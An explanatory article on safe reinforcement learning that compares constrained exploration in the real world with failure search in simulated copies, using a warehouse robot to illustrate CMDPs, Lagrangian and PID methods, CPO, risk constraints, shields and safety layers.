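# Safe exploration during operation and failure search in isolated copies: two ways to learn without causing harm

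## What problem do the two strategies address?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody shows the agent the correct actions, so it has to try different ones, and some turn out badly. A bad action in a video game loses points, but one in a factory or on a road can injure someone. Engineers have two broad ways to deal with this risk. In safe exploration, the agent learns in the real world with limits on what it may try, so that harm stays within a set bound throughout learning. In the other strategy, the failures happen in an isolated copy of the system, which runs in a simulator or sandbox with no connection to the real world. The copy can fail as often as needed, and engineers then transfer what it learned to the system people use.

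An imaginary warehouse robot carries boxes from a loading dock to a packing station. Its only known route, a wide main corridor, takes 60 seconds. A narrower aisle between the shelves, where people pick goods by hand, could take 40 seconds if the robot handled it well. To do that, the robot has to learn how fast it can corner with a load, how much room to leave a person crouching at a bottom shelf, and how far it slides when it brakes on a polished floor.

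With safe exploration, the robot learns these things in the working warehouse. It enters the aisle at walking pace, a separate component blocks any movement that would bring it within a metre of a person, and the operator raises the speed limit as evidence accumulates. With an isolated copy, engineers simulate the warehouse, including its shelves and pickers, and let a copy of the robot's software drive into them many thousands of times. Once the copy gets through reliably, they install its driving rule on the real robot.

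### How the robot learns, and why it must explore

At each moment the agent observes a state, which here includes the robot's position, speed and load, and where the people are. It chooses an action, such as a steering and acceleration command, and then receives a number called the reward. In the warehouse, the reward might be −1 for every second that passes and +100 on delivery. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is often a neural network. An episode is one run from dock to packing station, after which the robot goes back to the start. Resetting a physical robot takes labour. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a person reset the robot after each episode of 250 or 1,000 time steps.

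Learning means adjusting the policy π to raise the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. People and shelves appear nowhere in this sum unless a designer puts them there, either as a penalty inside the reward or, in the formalism known as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), as a separate cost with its own limit.

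Suppose now that the robot's initial guess for the aisle is 70 seconds. A robot that always takes the route with the best estimate will take the corridor every day. Its estimate for the corridor will become more accurate, but it will never collect any evidence about the aisle, so its wrong guess will remain. To correct that guess, the robot must explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best known one because they may turn out to be better.

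In epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration method, the agent picks a random action some small fraction of the time. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and 5% of them are random, a 60-second trip contains about 30 random commands, any of which could steer it into a shelf. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods are blind to the risk of actions. More sophisticated exploration can be worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that following one exploratory plan over a long stretch has more potential for harm than taking random actions. Isolated random actions mostly leave the robot near its usual route, while a sustained plan to test the aisle at full speed will bring it to full speed.

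OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announces a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random when training begins. It notes that a barrier, or a switch that cuts the power when someone comes near, would keep people safe, but that such physical measures won't always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions. The warehouse robot is one such system, because it needs to learn to drive past the pickers and can't do so if it is fenced off from them.

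### Where the failures happen, and who bears them

Three questions tell the strategies apart.

| | Safe exploration during operation | Failures in an isolated copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where do the failures happen? | In the working warehouse | In a simulator or sandbox |
| Who bears them? | Pickers, stock and the robot, up to the limit the operator sets | During learning, nobody; the price is computing time |
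| What reaches the deployed system? | Everything learned, since the learner is the deployed system | What engineers transfer: a policy, a list of dangerous situations, a learned estimate of risk |

The better-looking answers in the right-hand column depend on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the copy learns to brake too late, and the pickers are then exposed to a failure that nobody planned for. Engineers call the difference between simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as a large number of smaller gaps, one for each physical mechanism that the simulation gets wrong. *Absolutist AI* (2023), a philosophical paper on machine safety, calls sandbox training the most straightforward answer to the exploration problem, but objects that some risk of extremely harmful action after deployment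 remains, however good the training. Safe exploration, by contrast, gathers evidence from the real floor and real people, but only from the actions that the limits allow. If the robot may never exceed walking pace near a picker, it gathers no direct evidence about what happens at twice that speed.

Engineers use the simulator for two activities that are easy to confuse, free training and failure search. In free training, the policy changes. The copy hits a shelf, receives a low reward, adjusts, and tries again until it seldom hits shelves. In failure search, engineers hold the policy fixed and vary its environment to find situations where it fails. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide failure search into three tasks: finding disturbances that make the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure,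 and estimating the probability of failure. In the warehouse, falsification might show that the policy fails when a picker steps backwards out of a gap just as the robot rounds the corner.

Free training can miss that case because the simulator rarely produces a backward step at exactly the wrong half-second. Failure search targets such cases, but it only produces a list of failures. To improve the robot, somebody still has to retrain the policy on those failures or add a rule that covers them. The isolated-copy strategy therefore uses both free training and failure search, often in alternation.

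Both strategies differ from offline RL, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and tries nothing, either in the world or in a simulator. For the warehouse, the dataset might be a year of logs from carts that people drove. Learning from these logs harms nobody, but as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains, the agent cannot know the consequences of actions that nobody took or test its guesses about them. If no cart ever used the aisle, the logs contain no evidence about what happens there, and a policy that prefers the aisle rests on extrapolation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly says that the method's safety depends on what the dataset covers. Usage of the term varies. As and colleagues, for instance, also count training in a simulator as "offline" because it happens before the robot meets the real world. The narrower sense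 is more useful for comparing the strategies, since a copy of the agent in a simulator can try the aisle, while an agent limited to logs cannot.

### From gas turbines to a research field

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) gave an early precise statement of the problem. The researchers, mostly at Siemens, wanted agents that could learn to run industrial plants without damaging them. They called a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition. It is critical if some policy can still guarantee this but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state, and safe if it is neither. For example, a warehouse robot is in a supercritical state if it is two metres from a picker, needs three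 metres to stop and has no room to swerve, even though it has not yet hit anyone.

Their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, shows why the distinction matters. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause "humming" in the combustion chamber, which damages the turbine if it grows too strong. The agent can change the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.05 per step, and at each step the humming is multiplied by roughly twice the new fuel level. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, close to the highest the turbine can give, but the agent can no longer prevent failure. Even if it cuts fuel at every step, the humming grows to nearly nine times its starting value by the sixth cut, when the reward drops below the fatal threshold of −1. An agent that judged safety by its current reward would therefore not detect the danger while it could still avoid it.

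Hans and colleagues proposed two components to prevent this. A safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed control to a fallback policy. The fallback policy, which they called a backup policy, returns the system to familiar states. The agent starts from a safe state and gradually widens the area it explores. In both of their experiments, it explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, and the data were enough to learn a policy whose average reward, 1.166, equalled the optimum. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the simulated turbine had only two state variables and they left the trial on a real plant to future work.

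In 2015, García and Fernández sorted research on safe reinforcement learning (RL) into two families. Methods in the first change what the agent optimises, for example by having it maximise the worst outcome instead of the average one, or by adding a constraint. Methods in the second keep the objective but change how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk. Their definition of safe RL requires reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", a robot that crashed ten thousand times in a simulator but never in the warehouse can satisfy it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, require constraints to hold during both training and deployment. Read literally, this would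 make the simulated crashes violations too, even though they hurt nobody.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the question to readers concerned with AI safety more generally. It grants that designers can often hard-code the avoidance of disasters, as when a robot helicopter's software overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the ground is too close. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. The paper then describes six more general approaches:

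- Risk-sensitive criteria, which penalise rare disasters or high variance and not only a low average.
- Demonstrations, which give the agent a competent starting policy, so that it has less to discover for itself.
- Simulated exploration, which moves as much of the trial and error as possible out of the real world.
- Bounded exploration, which lets the agent roam freely in a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm.
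- Oversight by a trusted policy, which permits only those actions from which that policy could recover.
- Human oversight, in which the agent checks doubtful actions with a person. The paper warns that there may be too many of these, or that they may come too fast, for anyone to judge.

Simulated exploration is another name for the isolated-copy strategy. Bounded exploration and the two kinds of oversight are forms of safe exploration, while risk-sensitive criteria and demonstrations can serve either strategy. According to the paper, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. The paper suggests combining the two strategies by learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world.

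Three years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei made a bolder prediction in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym. They noted that most of RL's successes up to then had relied on simulators, where agents can try things without consequences. For problems centred on interaction between people and AI, or on very complex systems, they thought useful simulators would be too hard to build, and that this would "cause a shift towards training directly in the real world". They based their case for treating safe exploration as a critical area of research on that expectation.

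In robotics, the shift has been partial at most. In 2026, As and colleagues wrote that most existing systems still learn entirely in a simulator or from a fixed dataset, with online learning "far from being the standard practice". The exceptions tend to start with a model that already works and refine it on the job. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) used real attempts at folding laundry and making espresso, and AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) uses experience from a fleet of robots. Some roboticists expect the field to move away from online learning. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will learn first by large-scale imitation and then by RL inside simulators.

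## How does a limit on expected cost constrain a learning agent?

A robot that keeps learning at work needs a safety limit in a form that its learning algorithm can use. Most researchers write the limit as a CMDP, a formalism that Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treated in a unified way. The agent receives the cost at every step alongside the reward, and the designer chooses the budget d. With J_r(π) now standing for the expected total reward, the expected total cost has the same form:

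J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

The agent's problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

In the warehouse, the cost could be 1 for every step the robot spends within a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. At ten steps a second, and ignoring the discount factor γ, a budget of 25 lets the robot spend an average of two and a half seconds per trip that close to someone.

The best policy under such a budget sometimes has to act at random. Suppose the robot can take the aisle in 40 seconds with 60 unsafe steps, or the corridor in 60 seconds with none. Always taking the aisle would exceed the budget of 25 unsafe steps per trip, while always taking the corridor would be slower than necessary, using none of it. The robot does best by choosing the aisle at random on 25 trips out of 60, which gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average time of about 52 seconds. Kushwaha and colleagues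 credit Altman with the general result for problems with finitely many states, which is that some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step, but that rule may have to mix actions. If the designers know exactly how the environment behaves and the problem is small, they can find this policy by linear programming. They solve for how often the agent takes each action in each state, since both reward and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. A robot that learns by trial and error has no exact model of its environment, so it needs other methods.

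### Why not just subtract a penalty?

Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each unsafe step cannot make the robot aim for the budget of 25. With a reward of −1 per second, the aisle scores −40 − 60λ and the corridor −60, so the two are equal at λ = 1/3. The robot always takes the aisle if λ is lower, at more than twice the budget, and never takes it if λ is higher. Even to find this threshold, the designer would need to know the travel times and costs that the robot is supposed to discover.

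In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found the same abrupt change in behavior between penalty settings in simulation. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot learned to collect reward at a massive cost, while with a coefficient of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward.

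Ray and colleagues conclude that designers cannot convert a safety requirement into the right penalty before running the learning algorithm, and that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit what happens during training. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost does not make the system usefully safer. A cost limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reducing the cost further.

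### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. Its objective is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first changes the policy slightly to increase L, which amounts to ordinary RL with r − λc as the reward. It then measures the average cost of recent episodes and updates the multiplier λ:

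λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose λ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and the robot's latest trips averaged 60 unsafe steps against a budget of 25. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.01 × 35 = 0.85, so each unsafe step now counts for 0.85 in the penalised reward. Had the trips averaged 10 unsafe steps, λ would have dropped to 0.35. The maximum with zero prevents a negative λ, which would reward unsafe steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

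For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so computing the best λ at once always gives an extreme value: zero if the cost is under budget, and the largest permitted value if it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this "bang-bang" switching happens even when the cost estimates are exact. Changing λ in small steps avoids the jumps, but the penalty then responds late to changes in cost.

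In the warehouse example, the delay makes the robot alternate between the two routes. At λ = 0.5 the corridor is already the better route, since the tipping point is 1/3. But each update changes the policy only a little, so the robot is still driving through the aisle and λ climbs to 0.85. By the time the robot has switched fully to the corridor, its cost is zero and λ falls by 0.25 per update, to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. At 0.10 the aisle is the better route again, so the robot goes back to it and the cost returns to 60. An operator who looks only at the average cost over the whole of training could miss these swings, because the average can stay near 25. The multiplier is its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses, so if it neither drifts nor hits zero, those excesses must roughly cancel.

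Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault from control engineering. An integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error, tends to overshoot and oscillate. In their training runs, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They also noted that proofs that the Lagrangian method converges assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore exceed the cost limit before the penalty takes full effect.

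Their remedy was the standard one, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,prev)).

Here I is the running sum of J_c − d, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. J_c,prev is the cost at the previous update, and the designer sets the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

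The proportional term responds to the present excess. With K_P = 0.02, it contributes 0.70 when the cost is 60 but only 0.10 when the cost has fallen to 30, so the penalty starts to ease before the robot is back within budget. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so the penalty increases if the cost goes from 10 to 20, even though the robot is still within budget. The integral term is still needed because it removes any small excess that would otherwise persist.

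In a Safety Gym task where a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, the ordinary method's cost oscillated at every limit that Stooke and colleagues plotted, from 50 to 200. Proportional control damped the oscillations and kept the reward high. A much larger K_I also stopped them, but it made the penalty swing between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. Derivative control removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react.

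The designer still has to choose the gains. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID performance depends heavily on the gains and that good values rarely carry over to other tasks. Their controller also estimates other influences on the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and compensates for them. They report up to 74% fewer breaches of the budget. However, their method uses a temporary budget that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to d. This steadies training by allowing breaches of the real budget at the start, which is easier to accept in a simulator than in an aisle with people in it.

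### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy, not only the final one, to stay at least approximately within the budget. At each update, their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes the penalty from scratch instead of adjusting a multiplier gradually over many updates. It searches near the current policy for the best one predicted to stay within budget.

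The requirement to stay close is called the trust region. All the data come from the current policy, so predictions about a different policy are reliable only if the two behave similarly. CPO measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the states the current policy visits, and limits it to δ. If θ_k stands for the current policy's parameters, for example the weights of a neural network, one update goes as follows:

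1. Run the current policy and estimate the gradient g of the reward, the gradient b of the cost, the curvature H of the KL divergence, and the current excess Δ = J_c − d.
2. Find the parameters θ that maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k), subject to Δ + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ. The first condition is the budget, with the cost approximated by a straight line. The second is the trust region.
3. If no θ satisfies both conditions, take a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows: θ = θ_k − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b.
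4. Shorten the step if necessary until the estimates from the data satisfy the conditions.

If the robot's cost is 22 and the budget is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 3. If the cost is 40 and the longest permitted step would lower it by only 10, no nearby policy meets the budget, so CPO takes the recovery step, which should bring the cost down to 30.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one exact update, without the straight-line approximation, can overshoot:

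J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

The quantity ε is the largest difference, over all states, between the expected cost of following the old policy throughout and the expected cost of letting the new policy choose the next action before the old one resumes. The bound shows that smaller steps mean smaller possible breaches, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε, so an ε of only 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep to the budget exactly, but rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical. To leave a margin for error, they added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe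 Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui credit neither CPO nor the PID method with a theoretical guarantee of safety, during training or after it.

In Achiam and colleagues' own simulations, CPO held the cost close to the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian method with the same trust region did worse. In the circle task, it roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented such breaches but greatly reduced the reward. Ray and colleagues later found that CPO controlled costs worse than Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, so its advantage does not hold across tasks.

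### What an average permits

Even an algorithm that met the budget perfectly would limit only the average cost per trip. Suppose two robots each have a budget of 25. The steady one spends 25 steps close to a person on every trip. The erratic one has no cost on 39 trips out of 40, but on the fortieth it pins a picker against a shelf for 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. Both have an expected cost of 25, so they are equally safe under the CMDP. Stricter constraints distinguish between them. In the table, C is the total cost of one trip.

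| Constraint | Example | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| Chance constraint | P(C ≥ 100) ≤ 1% | Passes (0%) | Fails (2.5%) |
| Conditional value at risk | Mean of the worst 5% of trips ≤ 100 | Passes (25) | Fails (500) |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Per-state constraint | Expected cost ≤ 0.5 in every state | Fails | Fails |

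A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost reaches some level. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend it where failure is clear-cut, as when a robot hits an obstacle. The constraint does not measure how bad the failures are, so the erratic robot's probability of reaching that level would still be 2.5% if it pinned the picker for 10,000 steps.

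Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does register severity, because it is the average cost of the worst episodes. For a confidence level α it is

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/(1 − α) },

which for ordinary continuous costs equals the mean of the worst 1 − α share. At α = 0.95, half of the erratic robot's worst 5% of trips cost 1,000 and half cost nothing, so its CVaR is 500. With 10,000 steps it would be 5,000. Chow and colleagues enforced both kinds of constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, and tested them on an optimal stopping problem and on online advertising. *TRC* (2023) puts a CVaR constraint into a trust-region method like CPO. The drawback is the amount of data needed. In 100 trips only five belong to the worst 5%, so the estimate rests on very few events.

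A limit on expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint if the budget is small enough. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of trips contain any unsafe step, but a budget of 25 would allow an unsafe step on every trip.

An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within budget with probability one. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for it with the example of landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be enough. They add the remaining budget to the state the agent observes. This budget starts at d, shrinks with every unsafe step and triggers a large penalty at each subsequent step once it drops below zero. A robot can then keep its distance when it has three unsafe steps left but drive past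 when it has twenty. An ordinary CMDP policy can't do this because it depends only on the current situation, not on how much of the budget has been used.

The extra variable also deals with an older theoretical difficulty. Most RL algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, while limits on each individual run do not. Sootla and colleagues proved that the Bellman equation holds for their version, so any standard RL algorithm can solve it. But the theory gives certainty only as the penalty grows without bound, and Wachi and colleagues list the guarantee as applying after convergence, not during training.

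A per-state constraint requires the expected cost of the policy's action to stay under a limit in every state, so low costs elsewhere in a trip, or on other trips, cannot offset a high one. A single multiplier cannot enforce this, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to supply one for each state. The strictest form limits the actual cost of every action instead of the expected cost. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, where a single breach can permanently damage the hardware. They note that such limits are hard to learn, and that engineers often enforce them with a separate component that checks each action.

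### Does the cost function only move the problem?

All these methods rely on a cost function that someone has to write. Critics object that constrained RL only moves the specification problem, because designers who can't write a reward that captures what they want may do no better with a cost. If the warehouse cost counts steps near people but ignores boxes knocked off shelves above them, the robot can stay within its budget and still hurt someone.

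Ray and colleagues accept that costs can be wrong, but reply that nobody has to write them by hand, because techniques that learn a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes the prohibitions easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another, while a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, makes the more modest point that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

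Research on learning constraints from demonstrations gives the conjecture some support. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm is given the reward and computes the best route. If that route crosses a place the human experts never enter, the algorithm marks the place as forbidden and computes a new route, repeating this until its route matches theirs.

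A learned prohibition can transfer to new settings better than a learned penalty. Suppose a short route through a forbidden place earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the experts always take the detour. A penalty of 1.5 for entering the forbidden place would explain their choice, because it reduces the short route to 8.5. But if the detour earns only 8 in a new setting, an agent with that penalty takes the short route, while an agent that learned a prohibition still takes the detour. In simulation, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied constraints learned on a four-legged robot to a copy with two disabled legs and to a simple "point" robot with a different reward. Both robots reached expert-level performance, which neither of the two comparison methods achieved.

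The reply is weaker for hazards that the demonstrations do not reveal. Liu and colleagues stress that many different constraints can explain the same behaviour. If human drivers never use the aisle, their routes don't show whether they avoid it to protect the pickers or because their carts are too wide. A common way to choose among the possible constraints is to keep the smallest set of prohibitions that explains what the experts did. That set leaves out any dangerous spot that was not on an attractive route, so the transferred cost function won't penalise entering the spot even if a new task makes the route through it attractive.

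## How do shields and safety layers stop unsafe actions?

A filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, whereas a limit on expected cost allows any single action, however dangerous, as long as the average stays low. The filter sits between the policy and the motors, and it lets the proposed action through, changes it or replaces it. It needs a way to predict which actions lead to harm. Some filters calculate this from a model that engineers wrote, and others estimate it from data. The simplest filter is a person who watches the robot and can overrule it.

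### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute their filter, the shield, before learning starts. They need a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The model leaves out everything that has no bearing on the rule. It lists what could happen after each action, without saying how likely it is. The computation then has four steps:

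1. Turn the rule into a monitor, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state once the rule is broken. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the monitor's state stores the history that the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve moved.
2. Combine the monitor and the model into a safety game. The agent picks actions, the environment picks any outcome the model permits, and the agent loses if the monitor ever enters its error state.
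3. Find the winning region, which contains every position from which the agent can avoid losing forever. To do this, start with the lost positions and work backwards. Add any position where, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads to a lost position. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. The remaining positions are the winning region.
4. In each position, allow exactly those actions whose every possible outcome stays inside the winning region.

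A small grid shows why the third step matters. Suppose engineers divide the warehouse aisle into cells, and a pallet blocks the robot's lane. The robot moves at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 each step. The new speed applies immediately. At speed 2, the robot may also slide one extra cell on the polished floor. A position in the game is the robot's speed and the number of free cells in front of it.

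At speed 2 with no free cells, the robot has not hit anything yet. But the slowest it can go next is speed 1, which takes it into the pallet, so this position is lost. Hans and colleagues would call it supercritical. Working back another step adds nothing. From speed 2 with one free cell, for example, the robot can slow to speed 1, use up that cell and then stop. The shield therefore allows these actions:

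| Free cells ahead | Allowed at speed 1 | Allowed at speed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Slow down | None (the position is lost) |
| 1 to 3 | Slow down, hold speed | Slow down |
| 4 or more | Slow down, hold speed, speed up | Slow down, hold speed |

If the robot is at speed 1 with three free cells ahead and speeds up, it moves two cells forward, or three if it slides. Neither outcome is a collision, but after a slide the robot would be at speed 2 with no free cells left and could no longer avoid a collision. The shield therefore blocks the action, while a filter that checks only one step ahead would allow it.

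The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the engineers had left out the slide, the shield would let the robot speed up with three free cells, and the robot would hit the pallet the first time it slid. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model fails to capture. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one there is no way to know which actions to forbid. An agent that has to build the model while it explores faces a harder problem.

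A shield blocks too many actions if its model is too pessimistic. Suppose the brakes might fail at any step in the model. They could then fail every time, so there would be no speed from which the robot was sure to stop, and the shield would not let it start moving. Könighofer and colleagues recommend probabilistic shields for such cases. These allow an action if the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. The number of steps has to be finite because even a very unlikely failure becomes almost certain if the robot runs for long enough.

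A probabilistic shield also has to keep track of risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which the agent chooses at each step between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%. Suppose the shield allows the risky action whenever the agent could choose only safe actions from then on. Each risky action alone stays within the limit, but the agent can take one at all four steps, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To keep to the limit, the shield has to record whether the agent has already taken the risky action.

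A shield can be quick to compute if the rule concerns only a small part of the environment. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The game used to compute the shield has 602 positions. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, since the tank could fill up before the valve can close again. No shield whose computing time they report took more than two seconds. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle models with billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

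### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Pre-shielding lets the agent choose among safe actions, but it needs a learning algorithm that can exclude forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms can. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

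Post-shielding complicates learning, because the agent may propose one action and see the result of another. If the robot proposes to speed up and the shield makes it hold its speed, the next reward is evidence about holding speed. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out. For the rejected proposal, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either recording a penalty, which teaches the agent without any harm that the proposal was unsafe, or recording the same reward that the replacement earned.

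Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. A penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe proposals. With the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid them, because speeding up towards the pallet earns the same reward as holding speed. An operator who removed the shield because such a robot had not hit anything in months could cause a crash on the first day.

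Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield took the highest-ranked safe one. In a simulated grid where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse ones. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster and never hit a wall, while the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training.

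They also tested a shield on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all rule violations without lowering the score. But while the agent saw only the image on the screen, the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the game's internal state. A warehouse robot's shield has to rely on sensors. If they can't detect a picker crouching behind a shelf, the shield will class the position as safe and allow the robot to speed up.

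### Correcting a continuous action

Shields of this kind choose from a finite list of actions, but a steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range. For such actions, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed the safety layer, a final calculation that changes the proposed action as little as possible. It applies to quantities that sensors can measure and that must stay below a limit C, such as the temperature in a data centre. If c is the current value and a is the action, the layer predicts the next value as

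c + gᵀa,

where a small neural network computes g from the current state. Each entry of g is the sensitivity of the safety value to one component of the action. For a proposed action a₀, the layer then solves

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + gᵀa ≤ C.

If the prediction for a₀ is within the limit, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there runs along g. The answer therefore has the form a = a₀ − λg. Putting this into c + gᵀa = C and solving for λ gives

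λ = max(0, (c + gᵀa₀ − C)/(gᵀg)).

Suppose c = 0.5, g = 2 and C = 1, and the policy proposes a₀ = 0.8. The predicted value is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit by 1.1. The multiplier λ is 1.1/4 = 0.275, so the corrected action is 0.8 − 0.275 × 2 = 0.25. Its predicted value is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, exactly at the limit. λ is a Lagrange multiplier like the one in the previous section, but the layer computes it again for every action instead of adjusting it over many episodes.

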